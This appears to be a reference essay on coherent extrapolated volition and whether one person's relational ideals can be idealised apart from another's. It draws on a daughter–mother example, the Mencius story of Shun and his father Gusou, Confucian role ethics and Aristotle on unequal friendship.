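# Jointly defined ideals: can one person in a relationship be extrapolated alone?

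## Extrapolated volition and ideals that involve two people

Extrapolated volition is what a person would want under improved conditions, such as more knowledge, reflection and self-control. For example, a woman wishes she were a better daughter. She rings her mother every Sunday, loses patience within ten minutes and regrets it the next day. An AI system is meant to help her by acting on her extrapolated volition and not simply on her requests. It therefore has to work out what she would want if she were the daughter she wishes she were, which she can't work out herself.

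Some of what it takes to be a better daughter seems easy to work out. The daughter would want to keep her temper, and if her mother were ill and had told nobody, she would want to know. But much of what "a better daughter" means depends on the mother. It could mean ringing every day, or ringing less and no longer offering help that the mother takes as an insult. The mother may also wish she were less proud, or quicker to ask for things. If the AI works out the best daughter for the mother as she is today, it may arrive at a daughter who suits traits the mother wants to lose.

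The daughter's wish is a jointly defined ideal, which is one person's ideal whose content, achievement or origin depends on how another person develops. Most people have several of these, as sons, friends, spouses or parents. They raise the difficult question of whether anyone could extrapolate one person in a relationship while leaving the other unchanged.

The best-known proposal for having an AI act on extrapolated wishes is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky presented in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that a superintelligent AI should act on the wishes humanity would share if its members were extrapolated, supposing that its builders had already solved the technical problem of making it do anything in particular. The paper is informal, and Yudkowsky expected to revise it and warned that he might scrap the whole idea within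 a year, but most discussion of the subject still starts there.

### Fred and the two boxes

Fred wants a diamond, which is in one of two boxes, A and B. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but there is a sense in which he still wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this Fred's "volition".

The paper explains in four ways why giving Fred box A doesn't help him, even though he asked for it. He will be disappointed when he opens A and would have been happier opening B. If he chooses A, he will predictably wish later that he had chosen B, whereas if he chooses B, he will be satisfied. He wanted the box with the diamond in it, and A was only his guess at which box that was. If he had known where the diamond was, he would have chosen B.

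All four lead to the same box for Fred, so it doesn't matter which one we take as the definition. But they can differ for the daughter. If her mother is hiding an illness, the daughter might well be happier this year not knowing, yet she would have chosen to know and will later regret her ignorance. Extrapolating from her happiness would then lead to different advice about the same phone call than extrapolating from her informed choice.

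In the box case, extrapolating Fred is such a short step that nobody notices it, and we just say that Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky then makes Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence and asks him what the code of a safe and benevolent AI should look like. Fred would need years of education before he could answer, and different educations would produce Freds who write different programs. Today's Fred might not recognise any of them. But he already has some relevant wishes. He wouldn't want anyone to build a machine that fills the solar system with paperclips, even if he doesn't know what a paperclip is. The paper uses "the dynamic" to mean whatever procedure takes a model of Fred's mind, adds what the AI knows, and returns an account of what Fred would want, and most of the difficulty lies in that procedure.

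Yudkowsky uses three quantities, which he admits are ad hoc, to describe how well an extrapolation has gone. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. At short distance he would readily agree once he heard the explanation, at medium distance he would need long education and argument first, and at long distance he would find the result incomprehensible. Spread is the extent to which the extrapolation has several possible outcomes, because of chance or because nobody can compute which one will happen. For example, you might have a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you would refuse a banana if you got one and complain indignantly if you didn't. Muddle is common in families. The daughter, for instance, may feel smothered in the weeks when her mother rings and neglected in the weeks when she doesn't.

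He thinks extrapolation between human beings should stop at short distance. A helpful person shouldn't act on a friend's supposed deeper wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are bad at guessing such wishes and too fond of running other people's lives for their own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept his decision. He notes that society recognises dangerous exceptions, and names only parents and children. CEV would license an AI to go further, so it matters much more whether what the AI computes is really the person's own volition.

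The box case is a poor guide to the daughter's because improving Fred does not move the diamond. An extrapolator can look up the diamond's location, add that fact to Fred's mind and read off his new choice. A mother, however, responds to changes in her daughter. If the daughter becomes more patient, her mother may become more candid, and being a good daughter to her would then require something different. Extrapolating the daughter can therefore change the fact that the extrapolator was supposed to add to her mind.

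### The four conditions

CEV concerns what people would wish if they "knew more", "thought faster", "were more the people we wished we were" and "had grown up farther together". Yudkowsky calls this wording poetic.

The case of Fred and the boxes illustrates knowing more. Thinking faster also includes thinking longer and thinking better. For example, someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would see, after another week's thought, that three ropes and a teddy bear would do it. Both conditions apply fairly easily to the daughter, who could learn what her mother is afraid of and think through in advance the argument they have every Christmas.

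Her wish to be a better daughter belongs under the third condition. The paper's example of this condition is Fred, who has decided to kill a man called Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people and someone needs to stop him. An AI that could look into Fred's mind would find that he hates Steve and that his stated reason is a rationalisation. It would also find that Fred believes hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill, and that he hopes one day to hate nobody. When the AI extrapolates Fred's growth, that hope gets stronger over the years. When it extrapolates the effect of reducing his hatred, the extrapolated Fred rejects the plan and is horrified at his earlier self. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the murder out of Fred's medium-distance volition.

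Steve hardly matters to Fred's extrapolation. Fred wants to be a man without hatred, and we can describe such a man and work out what he would do without modelling how Steve might develop. The result would be the same whatever Steve's character. The case shows how to extrapolate someone towards an ideal he can hold by himself, which is probably why the extrapolation is so straightforward.

Extrapolating the wish to be better can also increase or reduce the spread. If someone is undecided about a basic question of what kind of person to be, hundreds of later choices may depend on the answer. But someone who can't choose between living in Detroit and living in Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if she were nicer. When a person's ideal is to be good to somebody in particular, all the ways the other person could turn out add to the spread, which Yudkowsky doesn't discuss under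 this heading.

The fourth condition brings in other people. A model of humanity's extrapolated volition, he writes, should not extrapolate the person you would become if you made your decisions "alone in a padded cell". People predictably deal with one another, so the procedure "must take a shot at extrapolating human interactions". He argues that this makes the extrapolation closer to reality and lets it include the social forces that make people nicer, such as ideas passing from one person to the next. It needn't include every social force, because people might judge some of them not worth extrapolating, such as the search for the most appealing trash-talk television show. To the objection that nobody can predict social interaction, he replies that it is probably intractable, "but no more so than individual volition", which is why he speaks of predictable extrapolations and of calculating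 the spread.

Under the rest of the formula, the AI should act where the extrapolation converges and where people's wishes cohere. Where humanity's future course is not yet predictable, it should leave the options open and wait for people to decide. The method should also follow people's wishes. For example, if Fred would not want a certain desire to count towards his volition, the procedure should leave that desire out.

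### Two readings of the 2004 text

Does CEV extrapolate people together, or one by one? The paper gives support to both answers.

The padded-cell passage supports extrapolating the daughter and the mother together. So does a later answer in the paper's list of questions, where Yudkowsky describes his idea as a detailed attempt to extrapolate "individual minds and their social interaction". He adds that the object is the volition of a population, not of any one individual. On this reading, they grow up farther in the same imagined world, each affecting the other. Joint extrapolation here means idealising two or more people together in this way, so that each one's changes affect the others'.

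His definition of coherence, by contrast, suggests separate extrapolation, which idealises each person without modelling how the other person's idealisation would change them. Coherence is "strong agreement between many extrapolated individual volitions", provided these are free of muddle and spread on the question at hand and no strong disagreement counters them. Strength and clarity matter as well as numbers, so a weak and muddled preference of 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent. Either way, one needs the individual volitions before one can compare them. When a questioner asks how the extrapolating works, he answers that he was thinking of "a detailed model of each individual mind", which also sounds like separate extrapolation. In principle the result approximates what would happen if someone reached into your mind, inserted new knowledge, had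 you sit and think for a year, and watched to see what your opinion was after fifty years of growing up.

The two can be partly reconciled. Perhaps people interact while they are being extrapolated and are compared as individuals only later, so that the volitions that cohere or fail to cohere are those of people who have already grown up together. That is probably what he meant. It still leaves open what the mother is like during the daughter's fifty years of growing up, which matters a great deal for the daughter. The mother in the model could be the woman of today, ageing in the ordinary way, or she could also be learning, reflecting and becoming more the person she wished she were. In the first case, the model would be run separately for every person on Earth, with only that person improved. In the second, a single run would improve everybody at once. "Had grown up farther together" suggests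 the single run, and the description of upgrades to your mind suggests the separate ones. The padded-cell passage alone doesn't rule out separate runs, because they would also contain plenty of social interaction.

CEV may not need to settle this. Yudkowsky hopes that the AI will apply "emergency first aid" to civilisation and leave the details of people's lives to them. Rough facts about the whole population might be enough for that. In his example, an approximate extrapolation gives 99 per cent confidence that a perfect one would show between 78 and 82 per cent of people agreeing on some proposition. An AI could know this without knowing which way the daughter would vote or how often she ought to ring home. He says that fine details of individuals may only add spread, or may fail to cohere with anybody else's. He would like to think that his own individual choices counted for something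 in the result, but he guesses that the method could work without that.

So the ambiguity is harmless if the only question is whether humanity wants to survive. But it matters when someone uses extrapolated volition to say what helping a particular person means, as the paper does when it introduces the idea with the example of Fred.

In the paper, Yudkowsky also considers basing the AI on individual volitions from the start, but rejects the idea. His main reason is that a collective procedure could later turn itself into an individual one, whereas an individual procedure couldn't rewrite the rules for how individuals affect one another. He also argues, when discussing infants, that an individual procedure would include things outside a person only if that person's own extrapolated volition brought them in. Both are reasons against using separate extrapolation as the foundation of an AI, but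 neither shows how to extrapolate people jointly.

A later account of the proposal, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, has even less about growing up together. Arbital was a website of explanatory articles, including several on AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the aims its builders intend. The article describes CEV as a goal for an extremely advanced AI whose builders are extremely confident that they can give it complicated goals, and says they should not try it with the first such AI they build. For an individual, the extrapolation has three core directions. She has more true knowledge, she considers more arguments and judges their validity better, and she has more reflectivity, meaning more self-knowledge and, to some degree, more self-control.

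None of the three involves other people. That might be because the list is described as being about individuals, but the Arbital page's opening definition, which is about humanity as a whole, is similar. It refers to what people would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could think as fast as the AI and consider all the arguments, and knew themselves perfectly and had better self-control, to whatever extent most of them would then want the same things. Nothing in this definition corresponds to the padded cell.

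The closest any of these three directions comes to including another person is someone to argue with. One of the Arbital examples is a person who wants revenge on the Capulet family but would give up that wish after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations over time. The other party to that talk supplies arguments but isn't changed by it, and the Capulets, who may have their own views on ending the feud, don't take part. An engineer who worked only from this account would very likely extrapolate each person separately, and might not notice that this was a choice.

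### Whether to merge before or after extrapolating

If extrapolation gives each person a volition, those volitions have to be combined, and people who write about CEV have disagreed about when. The forum post *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* argues for combining first. It observes that a fundamentalist Christian, a Marxist, a libertarian and a utilitarian may treat the people around them in much the same way. We can infer little from their ideologies about whether they are rude or kind, more about how they vote and give to charity, and most about how they would rearrange the universe if they had complete power, where one person's paradise would be hell for the others. The post argues that the condition about being the people we wished we were pushes the extrapolation towards those grand ideals, and so pushes people's volitions apart. The condition about growing up together is meant to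 reconcile the results, but according to the post it only obscures the difficulty. The post therefore recommends finding the coherent volition of humanity as it is and extrapolating that.

One reader of the post objected that social pressure brings people's behaviour into line quickly and easily, but their values much more slowly, if at all. That seems right, and it weakens the case for starting from present agreement. The case is weaker still for two people who are close. The daughter and the mother, for example, might agree today never to discuss the house. Merging them first and extrapolating afterwards would start from that agreement, even though understanding each other better might have led them to end it.

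Extrapolation may also have no single result. The *SIAI CV critique* argues that a prediction is a probability distribution over possible futures, and that there may be no one collective volition that holds across all of them. The 2004 paper calls this variation spread, and proposes that the AI hold back where the outcomes differ. That is a sensible precaution for an AI with power over everybody, but it doesn't help much when someone is asking what she herself would want.

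Two participants in an online discussion of CEV considered the question for a single person. One of them proposed extrapolating each person with her dealings with others included, giving those others weight only as far as she values them, and then merging the results. He wanted to merge from the bottom up because of what should happen when two AIs meet, each acting on the extrapolated volition of a different group. Unless their values are hostile, the AIs will negotiate, and their bargain should closely resemble the extrapolated volition of the two groups combined. We can expect this resemblance if each group's volition was itself produced by merging.

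The other participant replied that this puts the merging in the wrong place. If a person's experiences never change her values, any sound procedure will find the same fixed set, and merging people can wait until afterwards. But if they do change her values, procedures that model her with different courses of experience will return different volitions. He saw no fact about which of these was correct, since each is a way she might turn out. To get anything that deserves to be called her volition, one must already merge the different versions of her. He concluded that the real units of the process are parts of people rather than whole people, and that the process preserves one man's values no more than it preserves those of the state he lives in. The first participant conceded most of this. He added that even over short periods one can describe a person as several agents who compete and bargain,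 and that merging the parts of a person might need a different method from merging whole people.

The reply succeeds against the assumption that each person has a single extrapolated volition for a procedure to find. It is a stronger claim that there is no fact about which version is correct, and CEV offers a partial answer to it. People have wishes about how they should be extrapolated, and the daughter might say now that she doesn't want the version of herself who grew up farther under a bitter and frightened mother to count. Such wishes could rule out many versions but are unlikely to leave exactly one.

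Merging the versions also does little to help when they differ because the other person differs. Suppose that in half of the runs the mother grows more sociable and the ideal daughter rings every day, while in the other half the mother comes to prize her independence and the ideal daughter rings once a fortnight. A compromise, such as a call every few days, would suit neither mother. The daughter instead needs to know which mother she has, or will have, and that is partly up to her and her mother.

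### Three ways in which one person's ideal can depend on another

So far, "depends on the other person" has covered several situations that pose very different problems for an extrapolator. The three kinds of dependence below are working distinctions made for this reference, and neither Yudkowsky nor the Arbital page uses them.

Dependence of fulfilment occurs when my ideal is fixed but whether I can live up to it depends on you. For example, a man has quarrelled with his brother over money and knows he wants to be reconciled. He can write a letter, apologise and offer to pay the money back, but he can't be reconciled on his own. An AI could extrapolate this man alone and get his ideal right. It would need to predict his brother's response only to tell him whether the letter will work, and his ideal would stay the same even if his brother tore the letter up.

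Dependence of content means that what I must do to meet my ideal varies with what you are like, by a rule I could hold alone. Suppose a woman wants to be a good neighbour. That means not drilling before noon, because the nurse downstairs works nights, and knocking now and then on the door of the widower across the landing. Both follow from one ideal, which she could have written down before either of them moved in: find out what makes the building a decent place for them to live, within reason, and do that. An extrapolator can take the rule from her and look up the facts about her neighbours, much as it looked up the facts about the diamond.

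Extrapolating her volition requires choosing which version of the widower to consult. He likes a knock on the door today, but if he had thought about it more, he might want his neighbours to leave him to find his own company. If he also has a rule about being a good neighbour to her, then what each of them should do depends on what the other wants. Yudkowsky does allow for an order of evaluation that iterates into a steady state, though he has in mind one person's successive ideas of wisdom. Still, each party in a case like this starts with a definite rule, and the remaining work is to fit the two rules together.

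Dependence of formation, where the ideal I come to hold depends on how we develop together, is harder to deal with. Two violinists, one trained in orchestras and the other in pubs, start to play as a duo. Five years later, each has ideas about good playing that neither had at the start and that neither would have picked up from another partner. In the first week, neither has a rule in his head that determines what he would want as the musician he wishes he were. Either could say that he wants to play well, but the two of them haven't yet worked out what he will mean by it.

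Someone might object that this is dependence of content in disguise, since the violinist could also be said to have a rule, which is to play however he would come to think best after five years with this partner. One can describe, for any person, a function from possible partners to the ideals he would end up with, and a powerful enough extrapolator might compute it. But the violinist doesn't hold that function as a standard. It describes how he would change, and he might reject some of its outputs if he saw them now, such as the partner who would leave him content with sloppy playing. The good neighbour, by contrast, can endorse her rule in advance for nearly any neighbour she might get, and where she can't, as with a neighbour who wants help hiding stolen goods, she can add the exception by herself. A workable test for telling the two kinds apart is whether the person would endorse the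 rule before knowing who the other party will be. It won't settle every case, because people are often unsure what they would endorse.

The daughter's wish has some of each. A friendly Sunday call takes two people, however well one of them behaves. How often to ring and whether to offer help depend on what her mother is like, by a rule the daughter could probably state. But her idea of a good daughter developed over thirty-odd years with this particular mother, and the two of them are still revising it. An AI that applied her present rule to her mother's present character would get next Sunday's call about right. To predict what she would want after another ten years of those calls, it would also have to model how her mother would change.

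## Filial piety: Shun and the father who tried to kill him

The daughter's mother is proud and hard to please, but she wishes her no harm. Shun, a legendary emperor whom Confucians hold up as the model son, had a father who tried to murder him. Mencius, a Confucian philosopher of the fourth century BC, often discussed the story with his students, and it appears in pieces throughout the *Mencius*, the book of their conversations.

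Shun is a farmer whose parents hate him, and he goes out into the fields and weeps. The emperor Yao, who is considering him as a successor, sends nine sons to serve him and gives him two daughters in marriage, along with officers, cattle and grain. Shun marries without telling his parents. They send him to repair a granary, the ladder is removed, and his father, Gusou, sets fire to the building. They also have him dig out a well. He gets out unnoticed, and they fill it in, believing he is still inside. His younger brother Xiang claims credit for the plan and divides the property, assigning the livestock and grain to their parents and the weapons, the lute and Shun's wives to himself. When Xiang walks into Shun's house, he finds Shun sitting on the bed, playing the lute. Xiang blushes and says he was just thinking of him. Shun is glad to see him and asks for his help in governing. As emperor,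 Shun gives Xiang an estate, and Shun at last wins his father's approval.

Modern readers find this as strange as Mencius's students did. The blog post *What Is Shun's Awful Family Doing in the Mencius?* suggests that Mencius's circle would rather have avoided some of these stories, but was defending a revered figure whose legend it couldn't control. Even if that is right, to defend Shun they had to explain how a good son treats such a father.

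### What Shun wanted

A student called Wan Zhang asks why Shun wept, since he has learned that a son whose parents hate him should work hard and not complain. Mencius replies by citing an earlier teacher, Gongming Gao, who thought no filial son could calmly tell himself that he ploughs his fields and does his duty, and that if his parents don't love him, it is no concern of his. In James Legge's translation, which accompanies the Chinese in the Chinese Text Project's *Wan Zhang I*, Shun says these words himself, and he is asking what there can be in him that his parents do not love. On either reading, Shun has done everything a son's duties require and is still miserable.

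Mencius then says that the admiration of scholars, two beautiful wives, the wealth of the whole kingdom and the throne all failed to console Shun. Only being in accord with his parents could have done so, and at fifty he still longed for that. Shun's ideal therefore shows dependence of fulfilment, as with the man who wants to be reconciled with his brother. The ideal was definite even while his father remained hostile, but his father could keep him from reaching it.

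Shun's marriage shows that what filial piety requires can depend on the parents. The *Book of Poetry*, an ancient collection that Confucians treated as an authority, says a man must tell his parents before he marries. Shun didn't, and Mencius explains that his parents would have forbidden the match. Mencius also holds that leaving no heirs is the worst way to fail one's parents, and that a gentleman regards what Shun did as equivalent to telling them. Filial piety therefore allowed Shun to keep quiet, though it would have required him to tell better parents. Any son could adopt a rule covering both cases before knowing what his parents were like.

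The story shows much less sign of dependence of formation. In the *Mencius*, Shun wants the same thing at fifty as he did in the fields, and nothing suggests that his idea of a good son changed as he dealt with Gusou.

The father's change of heart seems to have completed the relationship Shun wanted, but not his goodness as a son. Mencius says that someone who is not in accord with his parents is not fully a son. Taken literally, that means Shun was not fully a son until his father, Gusou, changed. But in the same passage, Shun first does everything that serving one's parents involves, and Gusou is pleased as a result. If Gusou had died a year earlier, still hating him, Shun would have done just as much for his father and loved him just as much. It would be odd to call Shun a worse son for that, though he would have missed what he most wanted.

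### When the parent is wrong

A good son of Gusou can't do whatever Gusou wants, but the Confucian texts differ over how far he may resist. In the *Analects*, the collection of his sayings, Confucius advises gentle remonstrance (4.18). If the parents won't listen, the child should remain respectful, not oppose them, and bear the hardship without resentment. In another passage, a governor boasts of an upright man who reported his own father for stealing a sheep, and Confucius answers that in his own village fathers and sons cover up for each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Ethics* points out that Confucius doesn't say whether this holds for every crime, or whether the son should also compensate the sheep's owner.

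The *Classic of Filial Piety*, a short dialogue between Confucius and his disciple Zeng Shen, is less deferential. Zeng Shen asks whether obeying his father's orders makes a son filial, and Confucius is appalled at the question. He says a father whose son argues with him will not fall into wrongdoing, so a son must object when his father is about to do wrong.

According to "The Way of the Son", a chapter of the *Xunzi*, a text named after a third-century BC Confucian, a filial son disobeys his parents only when obeying would endanger them, disgrace them, or require him to behave like an animal. When he refuses in order to spare them danger or disgrace, he is still acting for them.

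*The School Sayings of Confucius*, a later collection, tells another story about Zeng Shen. While weeding melons, he accidentally cuts through the roots, and his father knocks him unconscious with a heavy stick. When Zeng Shen comes to, he asks whether his father has hurt himself, then goes to his room and plays the lute so that his father will hear that he is all right. Confucius is furious and refuses to see him. He reminds him that Shun was always there when Gusou needed him, but that Gusou could never find him when he wanted to kill him. Shun would wait for a beating with a small stick but run from a big one. Confucius says nothing could be less filial than to stand still, as Zeng Shen did, and risk making his father a murderer.

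Zeng Shen thought that a good son submits. According to Confucius, he had forgotten that his father also had a standard to meet, and that a son can help his father avoid failing as a father. On this account, Shun escaped from the well partly for Gusou's sake. A good son has to act on some view of what his father, once calm, would wish he had done, and forming that view is already a small extrapolation of the father.

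Mencius is warier of reproof within the family. He thinks a man shouldn't even teach his own son, because correction leads to anger, and the son soon retorts that the father doesn't practise what he teaches. He defends Kuang Zhang, whom everyone regarded as unfilial, by saying that he and his father fell out because they demanded goodness of each other, which is something for friends to do. His disagreement with the *Classic of Filial Piety* is partly about facts. A good son will object if objecting makes his father stop, but he may have to find another way if it only makes his father colder. An extrapolator would therefore need information about how Gusou took criticism to work out what Shun should do.

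### A role or a trait

The view that Shun was already as good a son as he could be before his father changed assumes that Shun could be a good son by himself. Henry Rosemont and Roger Ames, two American philosophers who translated the *Analects*, reject that assumption. They read Confucius as holding a "role ethics", in which a person's roles and relationships constitute the person. *Confucian Role Ethics* (Rosemont and Ames 2016) starts from the claim that we do everything in association with others. Roles such as son, teacher and neighbour specify the form of that association. They also guide our conduct, since there are good and bad ways of being a teacher. Rosemont and Ames regard the autonomous individual as a fiction and hold that "a good teacher and a good student can only emerge together". Presumably the same is true of fathers and sons.

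In *Achieving Personal Identity in Confucian Role Ethics*, Ames (2010) had already argued that achieving *ren*, the Confucian term for full moral excellence, is something "we either do together, or not at all." He draws on the modern Confucian philosopher Tang Junyi, who held that human nature is a disposition that keeps changing in response to whatever it meets, and that it doesn't determine those responses by itself. If Tang is right, there is no complete Shun for separate extrapolation to start from, which is a worse problem than missing information.

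The legend is awkward for this view. If good fathers and good sons can only emerge together, Shun could not have been a good son in the years when his father was trying to burn him alive, yet Confucians admire him most for those years. Rosemont and Ames could reply that Shun was able to grow through his other relationships, with Yao, his wives and his people. They could also point to Mencius's remark that a son who is not in accord with his parents is not fully a son.

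Another difficulty is how strictly to take the word "constitute." Rosemont has written that as his roles changed, through marriage and then fatherhood, he literally became a different person. If he meant this strictly, an extrapolation that reconciled Shun with Gusou would describe the wishes of someone other than Shun. The milder claim that nobody could be a person without some relationships avoids this result, but it doesn't show that Shun needed a better father to be complete.

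Other readers treat filial piety as a virtue, a trait that one person can have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts it among the traits of the exemplary person, and suggests that critics such as Ames object to the word "virtue" because they assume people must be able to have a virtue in isolation. The encyclopedia defines a virtue more broadly, as any quality worth aspiring to. This definition allows that people acquire virtues in their relationships, and that being a particular person's child can be part of who someone is. On this reading, Shun needed a father to be filial towards, but not a good father. A commenter on the post about Shun's awful family goes further and calls the father's behaviour strictly irrelevant to whether the son is filial.

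Another commenter in that discussion gives a reason to doubt this. He thinks filial piety includes respect, emulation and love as well as obedience, so a story in which the son survives by thwarting his father is an odd way to teach it. Shun can love Gusou and look after him but can't sensibly emulate him, so a bad father does make part of the trait impossible to exercise. The virtue reading still explains Shun's years in the fields better, and it can also explain his grief if the trait includes wanting to be in accord with one's parents. Shun would then have the trait by himself, but he would want something that takes two people. *Confucian Co-creative Ethics* proposes a third reading, in which the self is always creating itself together with others. That is close to dependence of formation, but it fits the violinists from the previous section better than Shun.

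Role ethics also needs some way to tell a good father from a bad one. Stephen Angle, a philosopher who works on Confucianism, makes this point in the blog post *Role Ethics and Criticism*. If being a good parent just meant being like other parents, people in a society where most parents are bad would copy them and get worse. Such societies don't always die out, as the long history of patriarchal practices shows. Ames uses words such as "harmony", "growth" and "focus" to judge how people perform their roles, but Angle argues that these words only work as criticism for someone who already values interdependence. He therefore asks whether the moral standard comes from the roles or from the commitment to interdependence.

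His example is Stan, who bullies his family, cheats on his wife, fawns on his bosses and ignores his neighbours. Stan earns a good salary and considers himself a good father. If we tell him that his family life lacks harmony, he can answer that he isn't interested in harmony and only wants to go on being a good father. One commenter replies that a more harmonious home has more of the goods that parenthood itself offers, so harmony isn't an extra value brought in from outside. Similarly, telling musicians to play with more energy asks them for more of what is already in the music. This is a good answer for people who can already recognise the goods of parenthood, but Stan can't, and it seems Gusou couldn't either.

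Idealising Gusou under CEV's third condition would make him more the father he wished he were, but Mencius tells us almost nothing about what he wished. If he thought a good father was one whose sons do as they are told, making him more like that would not help Shun. To rule out that outcome, the extrapolator would need either a standard of fatherhood that did not come from Gusou or some confidence that knowledge and reflection would change his mind.

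### Extrapolating Shun

In the first case, the extrapolator leaves Gusou exactly as he is and improves only Shun, by telling him about the ladder and the well and giving him time to think. The improved Shun will marry in secret and keep away from big sticks, as he did in the legend. But he will also ask whether his father can ever change. Within the model the answer is no, because nothing Shun does has any effect on Gusou. A well-informed Shun might then reasonably give up and leave home. That decision would rest on a falsehood, because in the legend his service eventually won his father over. So even if the extrapolator improves only Shun, its model has to let Gusou respond at least as an ordinary man would.

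Extrapolating Shun also means deciding what to do about his grief. A modern counsellor might expect a wiser Shun to see that his father's hatred isn't his fault and to stop minding it. Gongming Gao would say that a son who stopped minding had become worse. Under CEV, Shun's own wishes about how he is extrapolated should count, and the Shun of the *Mencius* would surely not want to become a man who didn't care whether his father loved him.

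Suppose the extrapolator idealises Gusou separately. It tells him that his son is loyal and that Xiang wants the property, and it lets him reflect for a year. This Gusou is horrified by what he has done, and the ideal son for him would ask his permission to marry and climb any roof he pointed to. If the real Shun behaved that way toward his real father, he would die in the granary. Shun avoided this mistake with Xiang by responding warmly to his show of affection while guarding against his actual character. Mencius says that Shun was sincerely pleased to see Xiang, because Xiang came to him in the manner of a loving brother. But when Shun made him a prince, he appointed officers to govern the territory and gave Xiang only the revenue, so that Xiang couldn't oppress the people there.

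The idealised Gusou is more useful if the extrapolator asks him what he would want Shun to do about the actual Gusou. He would probably say that Shun should run from the big stick. He might also say that he would have wanted grandchildren. That would make sense of Mencius's claim that marrying in secret was equivalent to telling the parents, though Mencius doesn't explain it that way. Idealising the father separately works well for questions like these, which don't require knowing how the two men would have changed each other.

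It works less well for what Shun most wanted, which was to be in accord with his father. If both develop together, Gusou becomes less dangerous as he learns more, so Shun can be more open with him, and Gusou finds out what his son is like. If Gusou came to love Shun, he might want him to enjoy his marriage and get on with ruling rather than still be pining at fifty. Being in accord with Gusou would then mean longing less for his approval, which was not part of Shun's original ideal. The extrapolator would not have found this by improving Shun alone, and probably not by improving each man separately.

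Developing together doesn't guarantee a good ending. A Gusou who understood what he had done might be too ashamed to see his son again. Even the legend's happy ending is uncertain. Mencius quotes the *Book of Documents*, a collection of ancient records, on Shun's reverent visits to his father. In Legge's translation, as given by the Chinese Text Project, Gusou "believed him and conformed to virtue", but the Chinese can also mean just that he truly acquiesced. By then Shun was emperor and was supporting his father with the wealth of the whole kingdom, which Mencius calls the highest way of providing for a parent. Whether Gusou had reformed or been bought off, he might be content and change no further. The two outcomes could look the same from the outside, but only a reformed father would have given Shun what he had wept for.

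### The dead parent

If Gusou had died before he changed, Shun would still have owed him a great deal. Mencius quotes the rule that children should follow ritual in serving their parents while they live, burying them when they die and sacrificing to them afterwards. Confucius says that a son can be called filial if he doesn't depart from his father's ways for three years after the father's death.

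It isn't always clear which version of the father these duties are for. When the duke of the small state of Teng died, his heir asked Mencius for advice about the funeral. Mencius recommended the full three years of mourning. The heir's relatives and officials protested that no earlier ruler of Teng had observed it, and that in funerals one should follow one's ancestors. They wanted to honour the duke by keeping to the custom of earlier rulers, while Mencius wanted to honour him in a way he had probably never considered and might or might not have come to prefer.

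CEV leaves dead parents out of its extrapolation base, the set of people whose wishes the extrapolation starts from. Arbital admits that the dead have a better claim to inclusion than animals or aliens, because their extrapolated wishes would be less strange to us and some of them, such as the mathematician I. J. Good, contributed to the project. It excludes them because "the people who are still alive" is a simple boundary that people could agree on without much argument, and it includes everyone in the current political process. If a supermajority of the living, once extrapolated, thought it right to include the physicist Leo Szilard, the AI could include him. Otherwise he would be left out and, being dead, could not object.

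This is reasonable if the aim is to stop people fighting over who controls the AI. But Arbital includes young children and tribes that have never heard of AI, who can't rebuke anyone either. One of its reasons is that they will be present in the future, which doesn't apply to the dead. Another is that their relatives might take offence, and a son who has just spent three years in mourning might be offended if the dead were left out. In a comment on the article, a reader doubts that any of the rival boundaries is obvious enough to settle the matter, and imagines an old-fashioned man called Dennis who would give equal weight to every human being who has ever lived. Many people in a Confucian society might agree with Dennis.

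For most filial duties, though, the dead parent doesn't need to be in the base. The base determines whose wishes count, and an extrapolator can still consult a model of anyone who matters to those people. If the daughter's mother died, the daughter's own extrapolated volition would include a wish to do right by her, and the AI would need to know what her mother had wanted. In one way this is easier than when the mother was alive, because she no longer reacts to anything and the facts about her stay fixed, like the location of Fred's diamond.

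The extrapolator could take the dead mother as she was when she died, with the wishes she had expressed. It could also ask what she would have wanted if she had known more, as families do when they say that Mum would have told them to sell the house, but she can no longer correct a wrong answer. To work out what she and her daughter would have come to want if they had grown up farther together, the extrapolator would have to invent years of conversations that never happened. Those conversations could have gone many ways, and the more years it invented, the less the result would depend on the mother.

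None of these methods can reconcile Shun and his father. An extrapolator might work out that Gusou would have forgiven Shun and asked to be forgiven if he had lived another five years. Shun would no doubt be glad to know it, but he had wanted his father to be pleased with him, and Gusou would have died before that happened.

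## Friendship: when one friend improves and the other does not

Nothing Gusou did could stop Shun being his son. But friends choose each other and can part, so improving one of them may end the relationship. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle discusses a friend who becomes a god and a friend who becomes much better than the other.

### Becoming a god and outgrowing a friend

Aristotle mentions the god in a chapter that one English edition titles *Of friendship between unequal persons and its rule of proportion*. He thinks unequal people, such as a father and son, can be friends if the better or more useful one gets more love than he gives. But the gap can become too wide. Ordinary people don't expect to be friends with princes, and nobody can be friends with a god. He says no one can fix exactly where the limit lies, because a friendship can lose a great deal and still survive. Friends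 are also supposed to wish each other the greatest goods, and the greatest would be to become a god. But if my friend became a god, I would lose him, so perhaps I don't wish him the greatest good.

Aristotle answers that I wish my friend well for his own sake, but as the human being he is, so I wish him the greatest good a human being can have. He adds that perhaps I don't wish him all of that, since everyone wishes good for himself most of all.

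An extrapolator could use the first part of this answer as a limit, so that an extrapolation of my friend has gone too far if it ends in someone who is no longer him. Aristotle also applies this limit to a man's wishes for himself, saying that nobody would choose to own the whole world if he first had to turn into someone else. This fits with how he is usually understood. According to *First, Second, and Other Selves*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of essays by the philosopher Jennifer Whiting, rival readings of Aristotle agree that a person's psychological ties to a friend resemble his ties to his own future self.

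The second part of the answer is a worse guide. A man whose friend gives up drinking may miss their evenings in the pub, but that loss is no reason for an extrapolator to leave sobriety out of the friend's volition.

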